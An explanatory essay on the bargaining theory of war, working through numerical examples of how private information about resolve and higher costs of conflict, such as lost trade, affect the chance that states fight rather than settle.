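# Can Raising the Costs of Conflict Make War More Likely When Resolve Is Unknown?

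## Why states that could settle sometimes fight

The bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, often a piece of territory, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and uses up money. In the simplest form of the theory, where each state knows what a war would cost the other, any cost at all is enough for them to settle. Making war more expensive therefore does not change whether they fight, although most people expect it to make states slower to start a war. When one state does not know how much the other would suffer in a war, a higher cost gives both sides more reason to settle, but it may also tempt one of them to ask for more.

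Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, date the modern theory to the mid-1990s and credit it mainly to the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Earlier scholars mostly explained war by motive, arguing that a state fought because it wanted land or status and valued it above the cost of war. But most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a motive is not enough to cause a war.

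### Fearon's puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly and yet keep happening. Once a war is over, both sides would have done better to adopt the same final terms without fighting. This is true even of a winner that thinks its gains outweighed its losses, because it could have had the same terms without those losses. So before the war there must have been some settlement that both sides preferred to fighting, and a good explanation has to include what kept them from reaching it.

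Several familiar accounts of war do not explain why states fight when they could settle. One points to anarchy, the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other. Anarchy explains why a state can use force, but not why it would choose a wasteful war over a deal. Another holds that a state attacks when it expects the benefits of war to exceed the costs. Even then, the state would do better with a deal that gave it the same benefits without those costs. Fearon accepts that leaders are sometimes irrational and that they sometimes start wars whose costs fall on other people, but he asks whether war can happen when neither is true.

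He finds two main ways this can happen. The first is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. A state knows more than its opponent about its own strength or willingness to fight, and it can often get a better deal by lying about them. The second is the inability to commit. For example, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms later. He also allows that some prizes may be impossible to divide, but he finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such cases are really commitment problems too. Commitment problems are very important in arms control, but the puzzle about costs arises from private information, particularly about willingness to fight.

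Private information does not explain every war. Powell points out that the two sides in a long civil war usually learn a good deal about each other within a few years and then keep fighting. He also thinks private information gives an odd account of 1939, when Britain moved towards war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. His objection applies mostly to long wars and to opponents whose demands nobody would be willing to meet. Private information can still explain many crises in which one side misjudges how much the other will tolerate.

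### A prize of $100

Suppose State A and State B are in dispute over a prize worth $100. If they fight, each has a one-half chance of winning all of it, and the war costs A $20. The rest of the argument depends on what the war costs B. Suppose first that it also costs B $20 and that both sides know this, as in Fearon's own example.

A state's *war value* is what it expects to get from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its cost of war. A has a one-half chance of winning $100 and a war cost of $20, so its war value is $50 minus $20, or $30. B's is the same. Neither will accept a settlement worth less than its war value, so any split that gives B between $30 and $70 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. These splits form the *bargaining range*. It is $40 wide, the sum of the two costs, because fighting would destroy $40 of the $100 that the states could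 divide by settling.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's costs of war. A's expected value from war is *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*. These add up to 1 − (*a* + *b*), which is less than the whole prize whenever war is costly, so a settlement leaves something extra for the two sides to share.

Fearon measures a state's cost of war relative to what it stands to gain, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if its army would suffer few losses. He also needs to assume that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that leaders are not risk-seeking, and that the prize can be divided finely enough to allow a settlement. He considers none of these assumptions strong.

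The bargaining range does not determine which split the states will agree on. That depends on how they bargain. Under the simplest rule, A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if B refuses, they go to war. With B's cost known to be $20, A offers B exactly $30. B gains nothing by refusing (A could add a cent to make sure B accepts), and A keeps $70, which is $40 more than its war value. Powell explains that the side making the offer always wants to settle in this situation because it can offer the other side just what that side would get from war and keep everything the two save by not fighting.

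Changing B's cost, while both sides still know it, gives the following. A's own cost stays at $20 and its war value at $30.

| B's known cost of war | A's offer to B (B's war value) | A keeps | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $49 | $51 | $21 |
| $20 | $30 | $70 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $90 | $60 |
| $50 | $0 | $100 | $70 |

The chance of war is zero in every row. Raising B's cost makes B settle for less, which changes only who gets what. Raising A's cost doesn't make war more likely either, since it lowers A's war value and widens the range at the other end. If both costs were $50, the range would cover the entire prize and any split would be at least as good as war, a limiting case that Slantchev (2014) also points out in *National Security Strategy*. If both costs were only $1, the range would shrink to splits giving B between $49 and $51, and A would still make an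 offer inside it.

When everyone knows the costs of war, any positive cost is enough for peace, so raising the costs is neither dangerous nor necessary.

### When only B knows its cost

Now suppose B knows its own cost of war but A does not. Game theorists model this with several possible versions of B, called *types*. In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) use the word for whatever a player privately knows about itself. Here, B's type is a single number, its cost of war. A has some idea of how likely each type is but does not know which one it faces.

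*Resolve* is willingness to fight, and in this model a state has more of it when its cost of war is lower relative to what it could gain. A resolved type of B has a low cost and will hold out for a large share, while an unresolved type has a high cost and will accept a small one. Both types have the same, commonly known chance of winning. Fearon uses this model to show that two states can agree about who would win and still fight, because one has misjudged the other's resolve. War therefore does not require a disagreement about relative strength, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued is usually how wars begin.

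If B's cost is either $10 or $30, war is worth $40 to the resolved type and $20 to the unresolved type. A has two offers worth considering.

A can offer $40, which both types accept, so there is no war and A keeps $60. Or A can offer $20. The unresolved type accepts and A keeps $80, but the resolved type refuses and A gets its war value of $30. An offer in between, such as $25, is worse for A than $20, because the resolved type still refuses it and the unresolved type would have accepted $5 less.

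A faces a *risk-return trade-off*. A generous offer is safe but leaves A with less. A harder offer gives A more if B accepts it, but B is less likely to accept. Moving from the generous offer to the hard one gains A $20 if B is unresolved and loses it $30 if B is resolved, so A makes the hard offer if it puts the chance of an unresolved B above 60 percent. At even odds, the hard offer is worth $55 on average, less than the certain $60 from the generous offer, so A makes the generous one. If A is 75 percent sure that B is unresolved, the hard offer is worth $67.50 on average, so A makes it, and there is a one-in-four chance of war.

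That war would be wasteful, because any split that gave B between $40 and $70 would have left both A and the resolved type better off, and A knew this when it made the offer. A took the risk because it could not offer more to the resolved type alone. The safe offer would also give the unresolved type $40, which is $20 more than it would have settled for. Economists call this extra $20 an information rent, and A will accept some risk of war to avoid paying it.

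The mechanism also works with more than two types. Fearon uses a continuous range of possible costs. A raises its demand by another dollar as long as it expects to gain more from the types that would still accept than it would lose by fighting the types that would now refuse. Fearon proves that under broad conditions, and provided that A's own cost of war is not too large, A's best demand carries some chance of war.

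The War of the Bavarian Succession, an example Baliga and Sjöström take from Blainey, fits the pattern well. In January 1778 Joseph of Austria quietly moved troops into Bavaria. He expected to get away with it because King Frederick of Prussia was old, had gout and seemed unlikely to fight over it, but Frederick went to war.

The Bavarian case also suggests why A might be limited to a single offer. In the model, A cannot make a better offer after B refuses, even though the refusal has shown A that B is resolved. Fearon describes A's move as a fait accompli, in which A takes what it wants and B must accept it or go to war. An army that has already occupied a province may lose a great deal by withdrawing. Not every crisis looks like this, and in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) show that other procedures can end in a delayed agreement.

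### Why B cannot simply say how resolved it is

The risk of war arises entirely because A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, and B could apparently remove that risk by telling A. A resolved B would like to say that its cost is only $10, because A would then offer $40 and they would avoid a war.

If saying "our cost is only $10" were enough to get an offer of $40, an unresolved B would say it too, so A would learn nothing from hearing it. Fearon proves a general version of this. He lets B make any announcement before A moves, as long as the announcement costs nothing. In any equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B has said, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

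His main historical example is July 1914. Germany was backing Austria's plans to crush Serbia, and a great deal depended on whether Russia and Britain would fight over it. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join in, the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, remarked to his assistant that the British and French might be answering one bluff with another. The Germans had reason to suspect a bluff, since a Russia that was bluffing would have sent much the same messages.

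Germany also concealed how firmly it stood behind Austria, because Bethmann Hollweg did not want his country to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had already become harder for everyone.

B can show its resolve more convincingly through a costly signal than through talk. It can mobilise troops or sign an alliance, or its leaders can stake their position at home on a public promise to fight. A learns something from such a signal only if an unresolved B would be reluctant to copy it. Because war is what an unresolved B fears most, the signals that persuade A are often those that create a real danger of war. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by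 miscalculation and may even add to it.

A therefore has to choose its offer without knowing which type of B it faces, which makes the effect of a higher cost of war hard to predict. Suppose war becomes more costly for every type of B. Each type's war value falls and each would settle for less, so the bargaining range is wider whichever type A is facing. If A left its offer unchanged, fewer types would refuse it. But A also knows that B would now accept less, so it could cut its offer instead. Fearon thought that private information might be more likely to cause war when the bargaining range is narrow, in which case a wider range would make war less likely. Whether it does depends on whether A uses the wider range to reduce the risk of refusal or to demand more.

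## The view that higher costs make war less likely

Political scientists have debated whether higher costs make war less likely mostly in connection with trade. Countries that trade with each other usually lose at least some of that trade if they fight, so trade adds to the cost of war for both. The claim that the threat of this loss keeps states from fighting is called the opportunity cost argument, after the economic term for what a state gives up by fighting. Montesquieu thought in the eighteenth century that trade naturally leads to peace. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that European governments integrated their trade after 1945 mainly to prevent another world war.

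Most statistical studies find that countries that trade more fight less, but opportunity cost may not be the reason. The opportunity cost argument also needs to include how A responds when it sees that B has more to lose.

### A can simply ask for more

In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) accept that trading countries fight less but deny that fear of losing trade is usually the reason. If one country becomes more reluctant to fight, its rival can demand more without running a greater risk of war.

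Their example keeps the $100 prize, even odds and $20 cost of war for A, but B's cost can be anything from $0 to $40, with every amount equally likely. B's war value is therefore between $10 and $50. According to Gartzke and colleagues, A offers $30, the war value of a B with the average cost of $20. Types with a higher cost accept and the rest fight, so the chance of war is one-half.

Now suppose that A and B trade, and that each gains $10 from the trade but loses it if they fight. If A still offered $30, accepting would be worth $40 to B, only types with a cost below $10 would fight, and the chance of war would fall to a quarter. Gartzke and colleagues think the usual argument goes wrong by assuming that A's offer stays the same, because A knows about the trade too and "simply demands commensurately more". A offers $20, which together with the $10 from trade is worth the same $30 to B as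 before. The same types therefore fight, so the chance of war is still one-half, and trade has only given A better terms.

Gartzke and colleagues accept that very high costs can prevent war, as they might between nuclear powers. If war would cost B between $50 and $90, B would rather give up the whole prize than fight, and A cannot demand more than the whole prize. But they doubt that lost trade is often so costly compared with what is at stake, except in minor disputes. They think trade usually helps in a different way, by letting states show their resolve through economic measures instead of force.

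When A knows B's cost, it takes everything without risking war. In this example, A does not know B's cost, so its offer may lead to war.

### What A loses if B refuses

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, argue that Gartzke and colleagues made a mathematical mistake by holding the chance of war at one-half and then adjusting A's offer to fit, instead of working out which offer was best for A. *International Organization*, which had published the original argument, published the reply under the same title (Polachek and Xiang 2010).

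Their model has the same take-it-or-leave-it offer. The prize is worth *W* and A wins a war with probability *p*. War costs A an amount *c*₁ and B an amount *c*₂. Each cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each state knows only its own. If A offers B an amount *s* and B accepts, A keeps *W* − *s*. If B refuses, A expects *pW* − *c*₁ and B expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *c*₂.

B moves last, so it accepts the offer if *s* is at least its war value, (1 − *p*)*W* − *c*₂. Types of B with a cost below the cut-off *k* = (1 − *p*)*W* − *s* therefore fight, and the rest accept. Because B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, *k* is also the chance of war. A harder offer, meaning a lower *s*, raises *k*.

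If B accepts, A keeps *W* − *s*, which equals *pW* + *k*. A's expected payoff is then

(1 − *k*)(*pW* + *k*) + *k*(*pW* − *c*₁).

Suppose A makes its offer slightly harder. It gains a little from every type that still accepts, and the chance of meeting one of these is 1 − *k*. It also loses the agreement with the type that was only just willing to accept. With that type A would have had *pW* + *k*, and it now gets *pW* − *c*₁, so it loses *k* + *c*₁. A's best offer is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal, where 1 − *k* = *k* + *c*₁. This gives

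chance of war without trade = (1 − *c*₁)/2.

The chance of war is one-half if war would cost A nothing and one-quarter if it would cost A 0.5. A higher cost of its own makes A more cautious because A bears that cost whenever B refuses.

Now let trade be worth *b*₁ to A and *b*₂ to B, and let war destroy it. Both states know these amounts. B accepts if *s* + *b*₂ is at least its war value, so A can offer *b*₂ less than before and still have the same types accept. If B does accept, A also keeps its own gain from trade, *b*₁. Peace is therefore worth *b*₁ + *b*₂ more to A at any given level of risk, while war is worth the same as before. The condition for A's best offer becomes 1 − *k* = *k* + *c*₁ + *b*₁ + *b*₂, and

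chance of war with trade = (1 − *c*₁ − *b*₁ − *b*₂)/2.

If *b*₁ + *b*₂ is at least as large as 1 − *c*₁, A makes an offer that every type accepts, so the chance of war is zero.

If A cut its offer by the whole of *b*₂, as Gartzke and colleagues describe, the chance of war would not change. A would gain no more than before from pushing a little harder, but it would lose more if B refused, because it would lose both its own trade and the saving that B's trade had allowed it to make on the offer. A therefore cuts its offer by less than *b*₂, which makes B more likely to accept. B's gain from trade reduces the risk of war as much as A's does because A benefits from B's gain through a cheaper settlement, which it gets only if B accepts.

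A's best offer changes by (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2. If only B gains from trade, A cuts its offer by half of B's gain. Gartzke and colleagues were therefore right that A would exploit B's dependence on trade, but they had A cutting its offer by twice the optimal amount. If only A gains, A raises its offer to protect its trade. If both gain equally, the offer doesn't change, and more types of B accept it because accepting now also preserves their trade.

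### The $100 example corrected

Polachek and Xiang then return to the $100 example. Without trade, B accepts an offer of $30 half the time. A keeps $70 if B accepts and expects $30 from war if B refuses, so the offer is worth $50 to A on average. A could also get $50 without risk by offering B $50, which every type of B would accept.

A's best offer is $40. B refuses it only if its cost is below $10, so B accepts three times out of four. A keeps $60 when B accepts and gets $52.50 on average from making the offer. The chance of war is 25 percent, half of what Gartzke and colleagues calculated, even before adding trade.

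With $10 of trade for each side, A's best offer is still $40. Accepting is now worth $50 to B, as much as the most resolved type could expect from war. Every type therefore accepts, so there is no war, and A gets $70: $60 from the settlement and $10 from trade. The $20 offer that Gartzke and colleagues proposed would give A $90 half the time and $30 the other half, or $60 on average.

Suppose A tried to keep the risk of war at 25 percent by cutting its offer from $40 to $30. Raising the offer by a dollar would then cost A about 75 cents on average, because three-quarters of B's possible types would already have accepted $30. But there is about a one-in-40 chance that B is a type that would fight at $30 and accept the extra dollar. Agreement with such a type is worth about $80 to A, including the value of trade, compared with $30 from war, so this chance adds about $1.25 to A's expected payoff.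 Because that gain exceeds the 75-cent cost, A should keep raising its offer until it reaches $40.

The same calculation gives A's best offer for other gains from trade.

| A's gain from trade | B's gain from trade | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $40 | 25% |
| $5 | $5 | $40 | 12.5% |
| $10 | $0 | $45 | 12.5% |
| $0 | $10 | $35 | 12.5% |
| $10 | $10 | $40 | 0% |

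The three middle rows have the same chance of war because the two gains add up to $10 in each. How the gains are divided affects only A's offer. In this example, a joint gain of $20 is just enough to remove the risk of war.

### When both sides negotiate

Martin and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that only A can make an offer. In their model, each state knows something about its own prospects in war that the other does not. Before learning this private information, the states agree on the negotiating procedure that would give them the highest expected welfare, and either can later walk out and fight. Each is tempted to exaggerate its prospects to get better terms. If war would destroy little, the two exaggerated claims may leave no settlement that satisfies both, and the talks fail. The more war would destroy, the more both can exaggerate and still agree. The chance of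 war therefore falls as the joint cost of war rises, and it rises with the amount of private information.

In the model, trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but their trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely. A country that trades widely depends less on any one partner, so it loses less by fighting that partner. Both effects follow from the view that higher costs make war less likely.

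Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply a newer version to the United States and China. They measure each country's opportunity cost of war by how far its consumption would fall if the two fought. They then add the two costs together and compare the total with η, a measure of how much private information the leaders have. The chance that a dispute ends peacefully is

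(joint opportunity cost)²/η²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the joint cost is 80 percent of η, the chance of peace is 64 percent. If it is 90 percent of η, the chance is 81 percent, and once it reaches η, peace is certain. On average, the country with more to lose makes a concession equal to half the difference between the two costs. Polachek and Xiang's model has the same pattern, in which the sum of the gains from trade determines the risk of war and half the difference between them determines how the terms change.

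The model implies that growing trade between 1995 and 2020 made war between the United States and China less likely but also weakened the American bargaining position. In its simulations, China's concessions to keep the peace were worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption in the mid-1990s and had disappeared by 2015. American tariffs on Chinese goods could recover some of that advantage, but they would also lower the costs of war and so make it more likely. Mayer and colleagues calculate that the best American tariff is 8 percent when they include the risk of war, compared with 13 percent when they ignore it. The simulations depend on assumptions about what a war would destroy and on a low initial risk of war. They show how large the effect could be if the theory is right, but they are not independent evidence for it.

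### A cost that is the same for every type

Polachek and Xiang's proof relies on the assumption that both states know what trade is worth to B and that it is worth the same for every type of B. Lost trade is then a *flat cost*, an added cost of war that is the same for every type of B. In the $100 example, B's cost of war ranges from $0 to $40 without trade and from $10 to $50 with it. A knows that every possible B has $10 more to lose, but is no less certain about which B it faces.

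The *spread of types*, *w* = *H* − *L*, is the difference between the highest cost that B might have, *H*, and the lowest, *L*. In this example it is $40 with or without trade. In Polachek and Xiang's general model it is 1, which is the 1 in (1 − *c*₁ − *b*₁ − *b*₂)/2.

The spread limits what A can gain from a hard offer. In the earlier example with two types, A could gain $20 or lose $30 by making the hard offer, so it did so only if it was more than 60 percent sure that B was unresolved.

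If trade is worth $10 to each side, the safe offer falls from $40 to $30 and the hard offer from $20 to $10. The hard offer is still $20 lower, so A can still gain only $20 by making it. But if B turns out to be resolved, A gets a war worth $30 instead of $80 (a settlement of $70 and $10 from trade), a loss of $50. A must be more than 71 percent sure that B is unresolved for the hard offer to be worth the risk. If A is 65 percent sure, trade therefore leads it to make the safe offer when it would otherwise have risked war.

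Mayer and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their model, the consumption a country would lose in war is public knowledge, and the leader's private information is a separate amount added to it. More trade therefore raises the cost of war without changing how much the leaders can hide. They mention a 2024 model by Tzavellas and Wei in which trade affects private information. In the earlier model by Martin and colleagues, a state's private information is a percentage of what it would have left after a war, so a loss of trade slightly reduces the hidden amount.

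In the formal proof in Gartzke and colleagues' appendix, every type of B has the same cost of war and the same gain from trade, but only B knows how much it cares about the prize. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so losing the same amount of trade is a larger cost for a B that cares little about the prize. Lost trade therefore isn't a flat cost, and trade widens the spread of types.

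Polachek and Xiang's proof does not cover this case. Gartzke and colleagues' proof does not settle it either, because they again choose A's offer to suit the average type instead of finding A's best offer. If types are evenly distributed, as they assume, A's best offer is one that every type accepts, with or without trade. If A doubled what it demanded beyond its chance of winning, only half as many types would accept, so the larger demand would gain A nothing on average and would add a risk of war.

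That result depends on the distribution of types that Gartzke and colleagues assume. In general, when a cost falls more heavily on an unresolved B, A loses more if its offer is refused but can also gain more from a hard offer.

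## The view that higher costs can make war more likely

If a higher cost of war makes an unresolved B much more willing to give way, A may demand so much more that a resolved B would rather fight. Raising the cost can then cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. William Spaniel and Iris Malone (2019) make the main case for this view in *The Uncertainty Trade-off*. The paper reconsiders the opportunity cost argument and uses relations between China and India as a case study.

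The view is compatible with the result that states settle when everyone knows the costs of war, because it concerns cases where A is unsure of B's resolve. A model with two types of B is enough to show how the risk of war can rise when B's cost of war rises. The illustrative model and figures below are not Spaniel and Malone's.

### When A makes the hard offer

As before, A wins a war with probability *p* and bears a cost of fighting, *a*, and the prize is worth 1. With probability *q*, B is resolved and has a low cost of war, *L*. Otherwise it is unresolved and has a high cost, *H*. A knows all of these numbers but does not know which type of B it faces.

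War is worth 1 − *p* − *L* to a resolved B and 1 − *p* − *H* to an unresolved one. A again has two offers worth considering. If it offers 1 − *p* − *L*, both types accept and A keeps *p* + *L*. If it offers only 1 − *p* − *H*, an unresolved B accepts and A keeps *p* + *H*, but a resolved B fights and A gets *p* − *a*. The hard offer is therefore worth, on average,

(1 − *q*)(*p* + *H*) + *q*(*p* − *a*).

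A prefers it to the safe offer if this is more than *p* + *L*. The *p* cancels from both sides, leaving *H* − *L* > *q*(*H* + *a*), so A makes the hard offer when

*q* < (*H* − *L*)/(*H* + *a*).

War then happens whenever B is resolved, which has probability *q*. If *q* is above the threshold, A makes the safe offer and avoids war. In the earlier example, where war costs B either $10 or $30 and costs A $20, the threshold is 40 percent. This matches the finding that A had to be more than 60 percent sure that B was unresolved.

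Because *p* cancels, A's chance of winning affects the terms of a settlement but not the risk of war, as long as an unresolved B would still insist on getting something. The threshold is also an upper limit on the chance of war, since A won't make the hard offer if the probability that B is resolved exceeds it. Anything that raises the threshold makes A willing to accept a greater risk.

### Tripling B's cost of war

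Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth $100, each would have an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost A $15. War would cost B $5 if it is resolved and $15 if it is unresolved, and there is a 40 percent chance that it is resolved. War is therefore worth $45 to a resolved B and $35 to an unresolved one.

If A offers $45, both types accept and A keeps $55. If A offers $35, it keeps $65 when B is unresolved and fights a war worth $35 to it when B is resolved, for an average of $53. A therefore offers $45 and there is no war. A prefers this safe offer whenever the chance that B is resolved is above one-third, as it is here.

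Now suppose that B's cost of war triples, to $15 if it is resolved and $45 if it is unresolved. A's cost is still $15, and A still thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is resolved. A resolved B would now accept $35, and an unresolved one would accept $5. The safe offer leaves A with $65. The hard offer gives A a 60 percent chance of $95 and a 40 percent chance of $35, or $71 on average. The threshold has risen to one-half, so A makes the hard offer, and the chance of war goes from zero to 40 percent.

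A changes its offer because an unresolved B would now accept $30 less than a resolved B would, compared with $10 less before. If A makes the safe offer, it gives up that $30 whenever B is unresolved, which A thinks is more likely than not.

A is no more uncertain about B's type than before, but a wrong guess now has larger consequences. In this example, the rise in B's costs makes war more likely only if A knows about it. If B's costs had tripled without A finding out, A would still have offered $45 and both types would have accepted.

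The example assumes that A cares only about its average payoff. A leader who disliked risk enough would take the certain $65 over a gamble worth $71 on average. Because these amounts are close, moderate caution could prevent war here, but a larger gap between the types would tempt even a cautious leader to gamble.

### Why a resolved B fights when war costs it more

The higher costs also reduce the value of war to a resolved B, from $45 to $35, so it would now accept some settlements that it would previously have refused. But A's offer has fallen much further, from $45 to $5, and a resolved B fights because war is better than that offer.

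The change benefits A even though it creates a 40 percent chance of war.

| | B's original costs | B's costs tripled |
|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | $55 | $71 |
| Resolved B's payoff | $45 | $35 |
| Unresolved B's payoff | $45 | $5 |
| Average loss from war | $0 | $12 |

An unresolved B loses $40 without any fighting, because its war value has fallen by $30 and it no longer gets the extra $10 from the safe offer. War has a 40 percent chance of happening and would cost each side $15, so the average combined loss is $12. A still comes out ahead because it gains so much from an unresolved B, so it would triple B's costs if it could.

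An unresolved B also has more reason to pretend to be resolved. With the original costs, it could gain at most $10 by persuading A that it was resolved. After the costs triple, it would gain $30, because A would offer $35 instead of $5.

### Two opposing effects

Raising B's cost of war increases what A loses if B refuses the hard offer, which makes A more careful. But it can also increase what A gains if B accepts, which makes A more willing to take the risk.

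At first, A would lose $20 by making the hard offer to a resolved B, since it would get a war worth $35 instead of a settlement worth $55. After B's costs triple, the settlement would be worth $65, so the loss would rise to $30, while the gain from making the hard offer to an unresolved B would rise from $10 to $30.

The safe offer is therefore a kind of insurance. With the original costs, A gives up an average of $6 (a 60 percent chance of gaining $10) to avoid an average loss of $8 (a 40 percent chance of losing $20). After the costs triple, A would have to give up an average of $18 to avoid an average loss of $12. The amount A gives up has risen by more than the loss it avoids, so A no longer makes the safe offer.

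The gain grows faster than the loss because A's own cost of war, *a*, stays at $15. The gain, *H* − *L*, depends only on B's costs and triples when they do. The loss, *L* + *a*, includes A's unchanged cost, so it rises by only half. If A's cost had also tripled, both the gain and the loss would have tripled, and A would have kept making the safe offer.

The lost trade in Polachek and Xiang's model is a flat cost, so it raises the loss without raising the gain. Their result and the two-type example are therefore each valid under its own assumptions. The effect of a cost depends on how it changes the gap between the types relative to what A would lose in a war.

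### How much B's costs have to rise

The next table shows the same calculation for different increases in B's costs, with A's cost kept at $15 and the chance that B is resolved kept at 40 percent.

| B's costs multiplied by | Resolved B's cost | Unresolved B's cost | Safe offer: A's payoff | Hard offer: A's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $15 | $55 | $53 | 0% |
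| 2 | $10 | $30 | $60 | $62 | 40% |
| 3 | $15 | $45 | $65 | $71 | 40% |
| 4 | $20 | $60 | $70 | $74 | 40% |
| 5 | $25 | $75 | $75 | $74 | 0% |

A starts making the hard offer once B's costs are more than one and a half times their original level. The hard offer keeps getting better for A until an unresolved B's cost reaches $50. At that point an unresolved B would give up the whole prize to avoid war, so A can demand no more from it. Any further increase improves only the safe offer, because a resolved B will still accept less as its costs rise. Once B's costs are more than 4.8 times their original level, A goes back to the safe offer.

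In this example, a moderate increase in B's costs creates a risk of war, and a very large one removes it. This fits Gartzke and colleagues' point that very high costs can prevent war. It also means that a government that raises the cost of war to deter it could make war more likely if it stops partway.

The effect depends on what A believes about B. If the chance that B was resolved had been only 20 percent, A would have made the hard offer even with the original costs, and tripling them would have left the chance of war at 20 percent. If the chance had been 60 percent, A would have made the safe offer both before and after. Tripling B's costs creates a new risk of war only when the chance that B is resolved is between one-third and one-half. Outside that range, the higher costs change the terms A offers but not the risk.

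### More than two types

The chance of war jumps from zero to 40 percent because the example has only two types of B. If B's cost can take any value within a range, A can lower its offer a little at a time, and the risk changes gradually.

In the $100 example from the debate over trade, war costs A $20, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. Without trade, A's best offer is $40 and the chance of war is 25 percent.

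If B's cost of war doubles, it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80. If A still offered $40, B would still refuse only when its cost was below $10. Those costs now make up one-eighth of the range, so the chance of war would fall to 12.5 percent. People usually expect higher costs to make war less likely, and they would be right if A's offer stayed the same.

But A can do better by lowering its offer. If it offers $39 instead of $40, there is a seven-in-eight chance that it saves the dollar, an expected gain of about 87.5 cents. However, B will now fight if its cost is between $10 and $11. There is a one-in-80 chance of this, and A would lose about $30 by fighting such a type instead of settling, so the expected loss is about 37.5 cents. Before B's costs doubled, that chance was one in 40. The expected gain and loss from cutting the offer by a dollar were then both about 75 cents,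 so A had no reason to go below $40.

As A lowers its offer further, more types refuse, and each refusal loses A a more valuable settlement. The savings and losses balance at an offer of $20. Types with a cost below $30 refuse that offer, so the chance of war is 37.5 percent. A's average payoff has risen from $52.50 to $61.25.

Doubling B's costs would have halved the risk of war if A had not changed its offer. Once A adjusts its offer, the risk is one and a half times its original level. The most resolved type had no cost of war, so doubling costs does not affect it and the safe offer is still $50, while every other type will now accept less.

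### When the types become more alike

In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) also finds that the amount of uncertainty affects whether the side making an offer risks war. Taylor models a government deciding how to divide resources with an opposing group whose military power is uncertain. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when the uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when it is high. This supports the idea that an offer acceptable to every possible opponent becomes less attractive to make when those opponents differ more. The model does not show that raising costs is dangerous, because the uncertainty is about military power rather than the cost of war.

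The same idea works in reverse. In *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War*, Malone and Spaniel (2021) find that higher valuations of the disputed good can make war less likely, not more likely as people usually expect, when a state is uncertain about its opponent's material costs of fighting.

The two-type example shows how this can happen. After B's costs triple, they are $15 for a resolved type and $45 for an unresolved one. Suppose B also comes to value the whole prize at $300 instead of $100, while A still values it at $100. B's costs are then 5 percent and 15 percent of the prize's value to B, the same percentages as before the costs tripled. A resolved B insists on 45 percent of the prize and an unresolved B on 35 percent. A faces the same choice as at the start, so it makes the safe offer and there is no war.

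Both types of B care more about the prize and hold out for a larger share of it. An unresolved B has raised its minimum from 5 percent to 35 percent, and a resolved B from 35 percent to 45 percent. The gap between the two minimums has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10, so A has much less to gain by guessing that B is unresolved. The chance of war has fallen from 40 percent to zero, even though both types of B have become more willing to fight.

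## Which kinds of cost raise the risk and which lower it

A flat cost such as lost trade makes war less likely in Polachek and Xiang's model, while tripling B's costs makes war more likely in the two-type example. Tripling them imposes a *proportional cost*, which grows with what a type would already lose in a war and so adds more to the costs of unresolved types. One formula covers flat costs, proportional costs, and measures that mix them.

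### A formula for the chance of war

Suppose B's cost of war is equally likely to be any amount between *L* and *H*, so the spread of types is *w* = *H* − *L*. As before, the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs A *a*. The formula is derived here from this standard model, not taken from a published paper.

A's choice of offer is also a choice of how much risk to run. Call the chance of war *r*. If A is willing to run that risk, it makes an offer that the most resolved fraction *r* of B's possible types will refuse. The type that is only just willing to accept has a cost of *L* + *rw*, so A offers that type's war value, 1 − *p* − *L* − *rw*, and keeps *p* + *L* + *rw* if B accepts. If B refuses, A gets *p* − *a*. A's average payoff is therefore

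(1 − *r*)(*p* + *L* + *rw*) + *r*(*p* − *a*).

As in Polachek and Xiang's model, A's best offer is the one where running slightly more risk would gain A as much as it loses. A small increase in *r* lowers the offer by *w* times that increase, which A saves with probability 1 − *r*. It also loses A an agreement worth *L* + *rw* + *a* more than a war. The two balance when

(1 − *r*)*w* = *L* + *rw* + *a*.

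Solving for *r* gives

chance of war = 1/2 − (*L* + *a*)/(2*w*).

If this is negative, A makes the safe offer and the chance of war is zero. The formula holds as long as A's offer to B stays above zero.

*L* + *a* is the smallest joint cost of war, which is what A and the most resolved type of B would together lose by fighting. The spread *w* is the most that A can overpay by making the safe offer, since the least resolved type would have settled for that much less. A risks war when the spread is larger than the smallest joint cost. In the $100 example, the smallest joint cost is $20 and the spread is $40, so the chance of war is 25 percent, as before.

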